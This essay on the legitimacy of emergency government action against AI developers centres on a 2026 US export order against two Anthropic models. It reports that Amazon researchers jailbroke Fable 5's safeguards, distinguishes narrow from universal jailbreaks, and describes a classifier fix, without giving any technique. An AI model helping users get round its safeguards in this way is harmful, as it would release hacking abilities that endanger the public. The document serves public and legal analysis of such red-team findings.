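# Emergency and Unilateral Government Action Against AI Developers: Legitimacy, Competence and Trust

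## What emergency powers and legitimacy are

Due process is the notice, reasons and chance to answer that a government owes a person or company before or after it takes something from them. A government that wants a company to stop doing something normally has to provide these first, but most legal systems let officials shorten or postpone them when delay looks dangerous. For example, a health inspector who finds rats in a restaurant's kitchen can close the restaurant that afternoon and hold the hearing later.

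In 2026 the United States government twice acted against Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In February the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk (a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, used to exclude it from procurement). Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that an appeals court upheld the exclusion by two judges to one in September, after a judge in California had found a parallel action illegal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by switching both off for every customer.

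In both cases the executive acted unilaterally, meaning without new legislation, prior court approval or the consent of the affected party. Unilateral action is distinct from emergency action. A ministry can take a year to decide on its own to drop a supplier, and a parliament can pass an emergency law overnight with every party voting for it.

### Emergency powers, ordinary powers and informal pressure

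An emergency power is authority to act faster or with fewer procedural steps than ordinary law allows, because officials think delay is dangerous. People often use the term loosely for any sudden government action. It helps to separate three situations, because a company can challenge different things in each.

- Some powers exist only in an emergency. Under the US International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Only then may the president block transactions or freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. A company can ask whether the declaration was valid and whether the order stays within it.
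- Officials can use an ordinary power in a hurry. The Commerce Department needs no declared emergency to require a licence for an export, and it can do so quickly. Anthropic described the June order as an export control directive, and the law firm behind Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation in the use of such controls. Here the company can ask whether the law covers its product, and whether the hurry excuses any step that officials left out. An ordinary power often has no expiry date, so a measure taken in haste can stay in force long after the reason for haste has gone.
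- Officials can also get their way with no formal order. They telephone, set a deadline or mention a contract that is up for renewal. A company that gives in has, on paper, volunteered, and it has no document to appeal against. Courts do sometimes look behind the paper. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the US Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution.

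One episode can contain more than one of these. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reported, from unnamed sources, a 90-minute deadline in June for Anthropic to take its models down, as well as the formal export controls. The two need separate scrutiny because valid export controls would not by themselves excuse an improper threat.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Political theorists use the word "legitimacy" in two senses. A government has normative legitimacy when it has the right to decide, and sociological legitimacy, which philosophers also call descriptive, when people accept that it has that right. Even if a court finds an order lawful, people can still dispute whether the government ought to have the right to make such decisions, or refuse to accept that it does.

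The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out the best-known sociological account of legitimacy, Max Weber's. Weber thought that people accept rulers because of tradition, faith in a particular leader, or trust in the legality of the system. People who believe in an order keep to it more steadily than people who follow it only out of self-interest or habit.

Philosophers differ over what gives a government the right to rule. John Rawls focused on whether the state can justify its use of coercive power. Joseph Raz proposed that one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to it by obeying the first than by relying on its own judgement. An AI developer, for example, already has reason not to help criminals break into computer systems. On Raz's test, a government has authority over the developer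 in this matter if the developer would avoid that harm more reliably by following official orders than by following its own engineers.

This makes legitimacy depend partly on institutional competence, which is how well a body's expertise, information, incentives and legal role suit it to make a decision. A department with nobody able to test a model would be poorly suited, however clear its mandate. The developer's staff might be poorly suited too, because although they know the model best, their employer earns money by keeping it on sale. An outsider who knows less might still judge better.

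The encyclopedia's entry also discusses Rawls's view that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, because legitimacy is the weaker demand. A person can therefore think an emergency order is mistaken, or even unfair, and still accept that the government had the right to make it. The entry also covers Bernard Williams's argument that a state must provide security before it can be legitimate, but must also justify how it provides it. On Williams's view, officials who stop a dangerous product have provided security but must still justify how they did so.

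### Who authorised it, how they decided, and how it turned out

Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argued that legitimacy leads people to comply with policies that hurt their own interests, even where they could easily get away with disobeying. Without it, a government would be ineffective or have to run a police state. Scharpf concluded that the more a policy takes away, the more justification it needs, so measures that severely restrict life, liberty or property need stronger arguments than measures that leave everyone better off. By that standard, withdrawing a commercial model that, in Anthropic's words, was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" needs a strong argument.

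The political scientist Scharpf divided arguments for democratic legitimacy into two kinds. The first, input legitimacy, is government *by* the people, in which decision-makers respond to what the governed want, mainly because voters can remove them. Elected office-holders generally make the positive policy choices, and independent agencies act under legislation that sets their purposes and means and that a later majority can repeal. The input legitimacy of an emergency order therefore depends on who authorised it. A president can point to an election, but has a stronger claim if the legislature also gave the executive this power for this kind of purpose.

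Output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, comes from policies that solve problems the governed share. Scharpf also included safeguards against the abuse of power in output legitimacy, but saw that they make government less effective because each one gives somebody another chance to block action. He contrasted the United Kingdom, whose institutions put few obstacles in a government's way, with Germany, where many veto points had made reform very difficult. Much of the case for emergency powers rests on this trade-off. If a danger is real and moving quickly, the delay caused by a hearing may harm people who have no part in it.

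In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt (2010) named the quality of the decision process, which comes between the authorisation and the result, throughput legitimacy. Her criteria were efficiency, accountability (someone answers for the decision), transparency (citizens can get the information) and openness to the groups with a stake in the decision. Speed is a form of efficiency, so an emergency order can be efficient precisely because it neglects the other three criteria.

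Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, reported a common assumption that good results can compensate for little public participation, and that strong participation can compensate for poor results. Scharpf was stricter, writing that strength on one dimension could not fully replace what is missing on another. In Schmidt and Wood's account, process differs from results and participation because a careful procedure cannot legitimize a policy that fails or that nobody voted for, but a bad one can cast doubt on a policy that works and has a democratic mandate.

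That asymmetry matters for emergency orders because their results are hard to see. If officials withdraw a model and no attack follows, the order may have prevented one, or there may never have been a danger. Schmidt and Wood thought throughput indispensable where results are uncertain in the short term and voters are far from the administrative process, and an order issued in an afternoon on national security grounds fits that description well. But they and Scharpf were writing about the European Union. Their work identifies what officials give up when they hurry, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh that loss against the danger.

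### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which public debate tends to merge. Trust is one person's response to another, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person who receives that trust. Judging trustworthiness means asking whether the person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a citizen might trust the Commerce Department to track shipments of machine tools but doubt its ability to assess a language model.

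More trust is a poor aim because people can misplace both trust and mistrust. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gave the examples of investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than measles. Obedience is also weak evidence of trust, since people's actions show little about whom they trust when they have no choice, as O'Neill (2002) pointed out in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. A developer that obeys a binding order within hours may have shown only that it takes the law seriously.

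Officials can give people usable evidence that they mean what they promise. O'Neill's example was a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which is good evidence of its sincerity. A government can do something similar by accepting a sunset clause, which ends a power or measure on a set date unless someone renews it, or by letting an independent body see the evidence and publish a verdict. Paperwork alone is not enough, and O'Neill also warned that elaborate systems of accountability often distract people from their real work and leave outsiders no better able to judge them.

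Legality, public acceptance and trustworthiness do not always go together, as two invented cases show. In the first, a legislature has passed an act that lets a safety agency suspend an AI model for 14 days. The agency follows every step and is right about the danger, but the evidence is secret and the main beneficiary is a rival firm with friends in the cabinet. The order is lawful, but most people conclude that the agency did the rival a favour. In the second, a president shuts down an unpopular chatbot by decree after a child's death. A court confirms that no statute gives the president that power, yet four in five voters approve.

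### Why AI raises the question

A few private companies hold the frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities, and control most of the information about what those models can do. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly served on OpenAI's board, told Axios that these companies have extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast. She expected any pre-release check to come under pressure to finish quickly. Letting government decide on releases instead risks what Axios described as secretive, high-stakes decisions with little public approval.

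The models also change faster than legislation. Toner suggested assessing each company's most capable models about every quarter, including unreleased ones, because staff could misuse them or an adversary could obtain them. Few legislatures can write a law in a quarter, so an official who sees a new danger will usually have to rely on a statute written for other products. Evidence also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic said in June that other publicly available models could already do what the government appeared to be worried about. If so, restricting one company's models would have provided little protection. But if the government had seen something the company had not, waiting for a full hearing might have been harmful.

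Outsiders have trouble telling which was the case, because much of the evidence in such disputes is secret or technical. Intelligence agencies protect their sources, and publishing a working method for getting around a model's safeguards would help attackers. Anthropic said that the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. There may have been good reasons for that, but it left the public with little evidence for judging whether the officials were competent and honest.

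Few of the people involved deny that governments should have some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the June order did not meet that standard. Axios judged that the United States now had the power and willingness to stop a frontier model, but no clear answer on who should decide, what evidence should trigger the decision, or how the public would know it was right.

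Anyone who has to take such a measure, or judge one, needs to answer these questions:

1. What exactly did the government order, when, and on whose account?
2. Was the danger serious and close enough to justify skipping the usual process?
3. Who judged the technical danger, and did they have the expertise, information and independence to do it?
4. Which law permits the order?
5. What notice, reasons and hearing did the company get, before the order or after it?
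6. How will AI developers respond, including those that the order does not touch?
7. What does the order cost allied countries, and what will they do about it?
8. Does the public have better or worse grounds for trust afterwards?
9. Which rules could the government have written in advance, and would they have led to a better decision?

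## Establishing what was done: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The evidence about the 12 June order is uneven. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters, on 12, 26 and 30 June, and journalists have read and quoted all of them. Anthropic gave its side in two long posts, on 12 and 30 June. The administration published much less. Six days after the order, Duncan (2026) noted in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the government had not officially explained it.

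Accounts of the hours before the first letter come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. The main named source for the government's side is David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, who posted his account online on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks introduced it as "what I believe to be true" after conversations inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand.

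### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block many hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can use them. Glasswing members had been using an earlier Mythos model since April.

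Anthropic said that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It is less clear whether officials agreed to the release. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and that the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later Anthropic was claiming explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Neither report cited a written approval, which would settle the question.

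Anthropic and the administration were already at odds over access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations to receive the model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The firm named in press accounts denied any such ties. The White House told Axios that it threatened export controls at that point, but a source close to Anthropic said the company withdrew the firm's access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also relayed a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that report is correct, Amazon's warning set off a measure that some officials already wanted.

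That warning concerned a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models worried him.

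Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but did not report what they said. Amazon has declined to discuss its conversations with the government. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scare, which gave officials some reason to take its warning seriously.

### Friday 12 June

The sources give this sequence, in US Eastern Time:

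- Early in the day, according to an administration official who spoke to Axios, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and failed.
- At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source in the same report, the government telephoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". The source said that the caller gave no details.
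- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter, by its own account. Axios put the time at about 5:30, and Herrera and Nolan at just after 5.
- By about 10 p.m. the models were offline.

The disagreement about the morning matters much more than the few minutes' difference over the letter, because if the official is right, Anthropic had most of a working day to respond to the concern. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came without any earlier sign that the government saw a threat. Call records would show which account is more accurate.

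The two sides also describe the demand differently. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, whereas the Anthropic source mentioned only withdrawal. The option to fix the fault would have been of little use if Anthropic had to finish within 90 minutes, but more useful if officials would have accepted a promise to start work.

Some later summaries conflate the deadline with the letter. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, for example, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the direction. On the Axios timeline, the 90 minutes ended at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. The letter took effect immediately.

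### What the letter required, and why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for a licence, "until further notice", before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

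Lutnick named a type of risk without giving the facts behind it, so two press accounts of his reasons that look contradictory can both be true. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), wrote that he acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible. The connection between the order and Amazon's finding comes from Anthropic, Sacks and unnamed officials.

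The term "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the order limited access to US citizens. This overstates the restriction, because green card holders could lawfully have kept their access. The order covered many of Anthropic's own engineers. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Lawyers dispute whether remote use of a model is an export.

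The quoted terms did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the requirement applied immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes an argument that the administration wanted the model withdrawn all along, and that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by revoking all access. The first claim is well supported. Sacks himself said the administration had asked for the model to be withdrawn, and an official told Axios on the day that it had to stay locked down until the government's own security was "hardened", perhaps within weeks. The claim about what officials knew is an inference. It matters in judging the order because a recall affecting every American user needs a different justification from a limit on foreign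 access.

### Partial restoration and withdrawal

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. The talks later resumed at a higher level. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that the company's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, and that chief executive Dario Amodei stayed hands-off, which people familiar with the talks thought reduced friction.

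On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex listed over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if officials worried more about who could use the technology than about how each version behaved. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

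He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. His public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed three undertakings that Lutnick attributed to the company in his letter:

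1. to detect and address security risks proactively;
2. to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
3. to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. The first letter had covered two named models. The settlement went further than the order in that Anthropic's commitments, backed by the threat of new controls, extend to models it had not yet built.

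In its 30 June post, Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It said it would provide staff and computing power for joint research as well. It presented these commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation.

The technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards too, the order is harder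 to explain, although strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

### How serious the weakness was

Sacks described the order as a last resort. He said a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Amodei, according to Sacks, answered that this was not serious and refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

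The government had information beyond Amazon's report. Anthropic had repeatedly called Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release. In April, according to Tom's Hardware, unauthorised outsiders had reached the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. On 11 June, the day Jassy called Bessent, Senator Mark Warner said the general who leads the NSA had told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that this was a planned exercise, not an attack. Officials who knew of that result, and then heard of a flaw in the safeguards on a closely related model, would have had trouble determining in an afternoon how serious the flaw was, and the public had access to that model in the meantime.

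Anthropic replied on 12 June that the vulnerability was small and that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which release one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which release a wide range. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

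By 30 June the company had more detail, and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It explained that it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A bypass can therefore get some of those requests answered without producing anything dangerous.

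Some outside specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report and brought her in to help assess it, so she was not wholly independent. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter against the restrictions that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute. Most of the signatories had presumably not seen the report, so their number indicates only how widely the profession objected.

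The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic assessed what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while Sacks was concerned with what lay behind the safeguard they had bypassed. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the first question. Anthropic named the models it had tested and described the results, while officials described the danger without offering test results of their own. On the second question, a narrow bypass found within days of release might have meant that a wider one was close, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

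Accounts conflict on whether the flaws found through the bypass were already known, and Amazon's report is needed to resolve this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarised press reports that the bypass gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were already known. Both could be right if the press reports described what Mythos can do in general and Anthropic described what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5.

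Accounts also conflict on whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic said the company did not refuse to resolve the matter. Anthropic may well have refused to withdraw Fable 5 while remaining willing to discuss a repair. Bove cited a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily, and the model did stay online until the evening. The new classifier suggests that officials were right that Anthropic could fix this particular fault, but the company, working with the government, took up to 18 days to do so.

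Officials and their associates also gave several reasons for acting. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, Sacks cited an unrepaired fault, and an unnamed official cited the need for time to strengthen government systems. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls. These reasons are compatible, but each implies a different condition for lifting the order. The order ended with a new safeguard and promises about security, which fits Sacks's account best.

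### The treatment of comparable models

Anthropic named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a model that could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Jassy's warning had not been limited to Anthropic.

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this view, it does not matter that GPT-5.5 could reproduce one finding, because a further breach of GPT-5.5's safeguards would release much less capability. But the order covered Fable 5 as the public received it, with its safeguards on. If the known bypass gave users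 nothing they could not already get from GPT-5.5, restricting Fable 5 alone protected only against a future, wider bypass.

After a request from the administration, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June only to selected partners that the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reported. The request suggests that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic. They still treated the companies unequally, since OpenAI received a request before a full public launch, while Anthropic received an order, with threatened penalties, three days after its launch.

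Some of the unequal treatment may reflect hostility. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. An administration official told Axios, "They screwed us." Sacks and a White House official both denied that the order was linked to the earlier Pentagon dispute. Hegseth welcomed the order but did not sign the letter, and officials hostile to Anthropic could still be right about a danger. A record that the government had tested rival models against the same standard before it acted would be better evidence of the government's motive.

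### What Congress asked and what it learned

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for that record on 18 June. Their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), is often called the Liccardo letter after its first signatory, Sam Liccardo of California. It contains twelve questions, with answers due by 26 June. The members asked whether only one developer had the capability of concern, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and who had prepared the technical evaluations. They also asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they gave the company the facts and a chance to fix it, under what conditions the order would be withdrawn, and who would decide.

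Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reported his testimony that the restrictions rested on national security concerns and were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Calling the restrictions a step towards such standards implies that the government did not yet have them when it issued the order.

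Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) raised many of the same issues in a letter on 3 August, which suggests that Congress still lacked answers. The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, but called the concern cited in June "undisclosed". They asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how they would treat developers with comparable capabilities consistently. They also asked what legal authority the government relied on when it told a company, formally or informally, to change a model under the threat of export controls. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

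The table sorts the record on each point. Its last column includes material that the government or the companies have kept private, whether or not it is classified.

| Matter | Documented | Disputed | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release | Anthropic launched both models on 9 June | Whether officials approved the launch or only failed to object | Any written exchange about approval |
| Amazon's warning | Amazon's researchers bypassed a Fable 5 safeguard | How much danger the bypass created | The full report, and what the five other companies told officials |
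| The hours before the letter | The letter arrived at about 5:21 p.m. and the models were offline by about 10 p.m. | When officials first raised the problem, whether they offered Anthropic time for a repair, and whether it refused | Records of the calls |
| The order | Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person | Whether officials intended Americans to lose access too | The facts behind the fear of foreign military intelligence use |
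| Comparable models | GPT-5.5 stayed available, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Whether Mythos-class models were dangerous enough to justify separate treatment, and whether hostility played a part | Any government tests of rival models |
| The withdrawal | Lutnick recorded three undertakings and kept the right to reimpose controls | Whether the original safeguards were already good enough | The BIS evaluation of the remaining risk |

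## Deciding whether the danger justifies skipping the usual process

A serious danger isn't always urgent. If a model's safeguards had a serious fault that nobody could exploit for a month, officials would have time to show the developer their evidence and hear its answer before deciding anything. To skip that step, they need reason to think that serious harm will happen while the process runs. Sacks defended the June order by arguing that the bypass was clearly serious. That supports some restriction on Fable 5, but it doesn't explain why the restriction had to start on a Friday evening rather than the following week.

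Theorists have long disagreed about who should judge urgency and under what limits. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the usual answers into two camps. Legalists want the law to provide for emergencies and to constrain what officials do in them, while extralegalists think that a serious enough crisis requires a response outside the law. Most of these writers had war, rebellion or terrorism in mind. AI differs in ways that support both acting first and setting tight limits. Some harms could be fast and irreversible, but the evidence is usually contested, and developers keep releasing new models, so officials could go on using a loosely limited power indefinitely.

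### The case for executive discretion

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains the classic argument for discretion. Legislators cannot foresee everything, so whoever holds executive power may act for the good of society where the law gives no direction, and sometimes against the law. Locke called this power prerogative. His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from the house next door. Prerogative lasts only "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled to provide for it", and Locke also thought the people could limit it by passing laws.

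Locke's argument suits a new danger that no statute mentions. But few people can see the evidence that a model is dangerous, whereas everyone in the street can see a burning house. Locke's time limit is also a problem, because by June 2026 legislators had known for years that AI models might become dangerous. An official who relied on Locke would have to explain why Congress's failure to pass a law was a gap to fill rather than a decision to withhold the power.

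The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, went much further in 1922, writing that "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt reasoned that no rule can list in advance what will count as an extreme emergency or what it will take to end one. He concluded that somebody must decide without a rule, and that this person holds the real power in the state. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) wanted to reclaim the idea of a state of emergency from Schmitt, who had used it to attack liberal democracy.

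A legislature that cannot predict a danger can still decide who may act, for how long and who reviews the decision. Schmitt had a point that prediction is hard, since a statute that lists the dangerous capabilities of 2026 may miss those of 2028. But his picture of a leader acting outside the law fits actual emergencies poorly. According to Balkinization (2023), a blog on constitutional law, governments typically produce immense amounts of law in a crisis, because a leader who wants the state to change course has to give it new instructions. They usually introduce emergency powers over weeks or months. Even in June, Lutnick imposed and lifted the restrictions through three formal letters.

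Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, make the modern case for judges to defer heavily to the executive in an emergency. They argue that the executive can act quickly, keep secrets and draw on its intelligence services, while judges work slowly, mostly in public, and know little about the threat. They accept that the executive will sometimes make mistakes or abuse its power, but doubt that judges would do better. American courts have long deferred to the president's view of whether an emergency exists, according to an article on the legal blog Notice & Comment.

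Speed and secrecy both matter for AI. A public hearing about a working jailbreak, for example, could teach people how to use it. Posner and Vermeule's claim that the government knows more is less convincing. Governments usually know the most about a terrorist plot, but a developer often knows more than the government about its own model. When it does, asking the developer is one of the quickest ways for officials to check whether they are right. Posner and Vermeule's argument therefore better supports acting without a judge's approval than acting without hearing from the company.

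### Emergency powers with limits

The Roman Republic let one person take emergency command under strict conditions. In Ackerman's account, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not name himself, so consuls had good reason to resist unless the need was real. A dictator served for at most six months and could not renew the term. He had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. The Romans appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed past his term.

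Ackerman thought it impractical to replace an elected leader during a crisis. A modern state could still give the power to declare an emergency to someone who gains no power from the declaration. The June order lacked that separation, since the Commerce Department both found the danger and imposed the restriction, and Kessler testified that no other agency had reviewed the order.

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes emergency powers provided by a constitution, a model descended from Rome's, from extra powers that parliament delegates by ordinary statute. Established democracies have mostly relied on statutes. The difference matters because a constitution can set limits that apply in every emergency, whereas a statute has only the limits its drafters included.

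Ackerman proposed a timetable of votes that become harder to win:

- The executive may act alone for a week, or two weeks at most if the legislature is not in session.
- A simple majority of the legislature can then keep the emergency going for two or three months.
- The next two months require 60% of the votes, and the two after that 70%.
- Every later extension requires 80%.

Shortly after an attack, nearly every legislator will vote for emergency measures. As fear subsides, the rising threshold for renewal lets smaller and smaller minorities block an extension. Ackerman expected that a president who would soon need the opposition's votes would use the powers more cautiously from the start. Under his proposal, opposition parties would also hold most seats on the oversight committees, which would get complete and immediate access to documents to prevent the executive from hiding its mistakes.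 In South Africa's simpler version, parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then for up to three more months by simple majority, after which every extension needs 60%.

Under Ackerman's timetable, the June order would have lapsed on 19 June unless Congress had voted to extend it, or on 26 June if Congress had not been sitting. Officials would have had to show their evidence to an oversight committee with an opposition majority. Instead, four members of the House sent the department a list of questions. The supermajority requirements would have had no effect, because the order lasted only 18 days. For AI, the early deadline and the access to documents seem more useful than the supermajorities.

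A harder problem is that developers release frontier models every few months, and each release could prompt a new order with a new deadline. Ackerman designed the scheme for rare attacks and conceded that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks came too often. To deal with repeated emergencies, he proposed lowering the threshold after each one only as gradually as it had risen. An emergency that ended at the 80% stage would leave a 70% threshold two months later. This rule would work for AI only if orders against successive models counted as one continuing emergency. The deadline would also have to apply to the order itself and not only to a formal declaration, because the Commerce Department needed no declaration in June.

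Other scholars doubted that any such design was wise. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted talk of saving the Constitution by setting it aside in times of danger. Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, criticized Ackerman's plan from the opposite side. Such a plan might defeat itself if a legislature too frightened to refuse the president is later too frightened to enforce the limits. Ackerman himself saw a risk that officials would use the new procedures in moderate crises simply because they were available.

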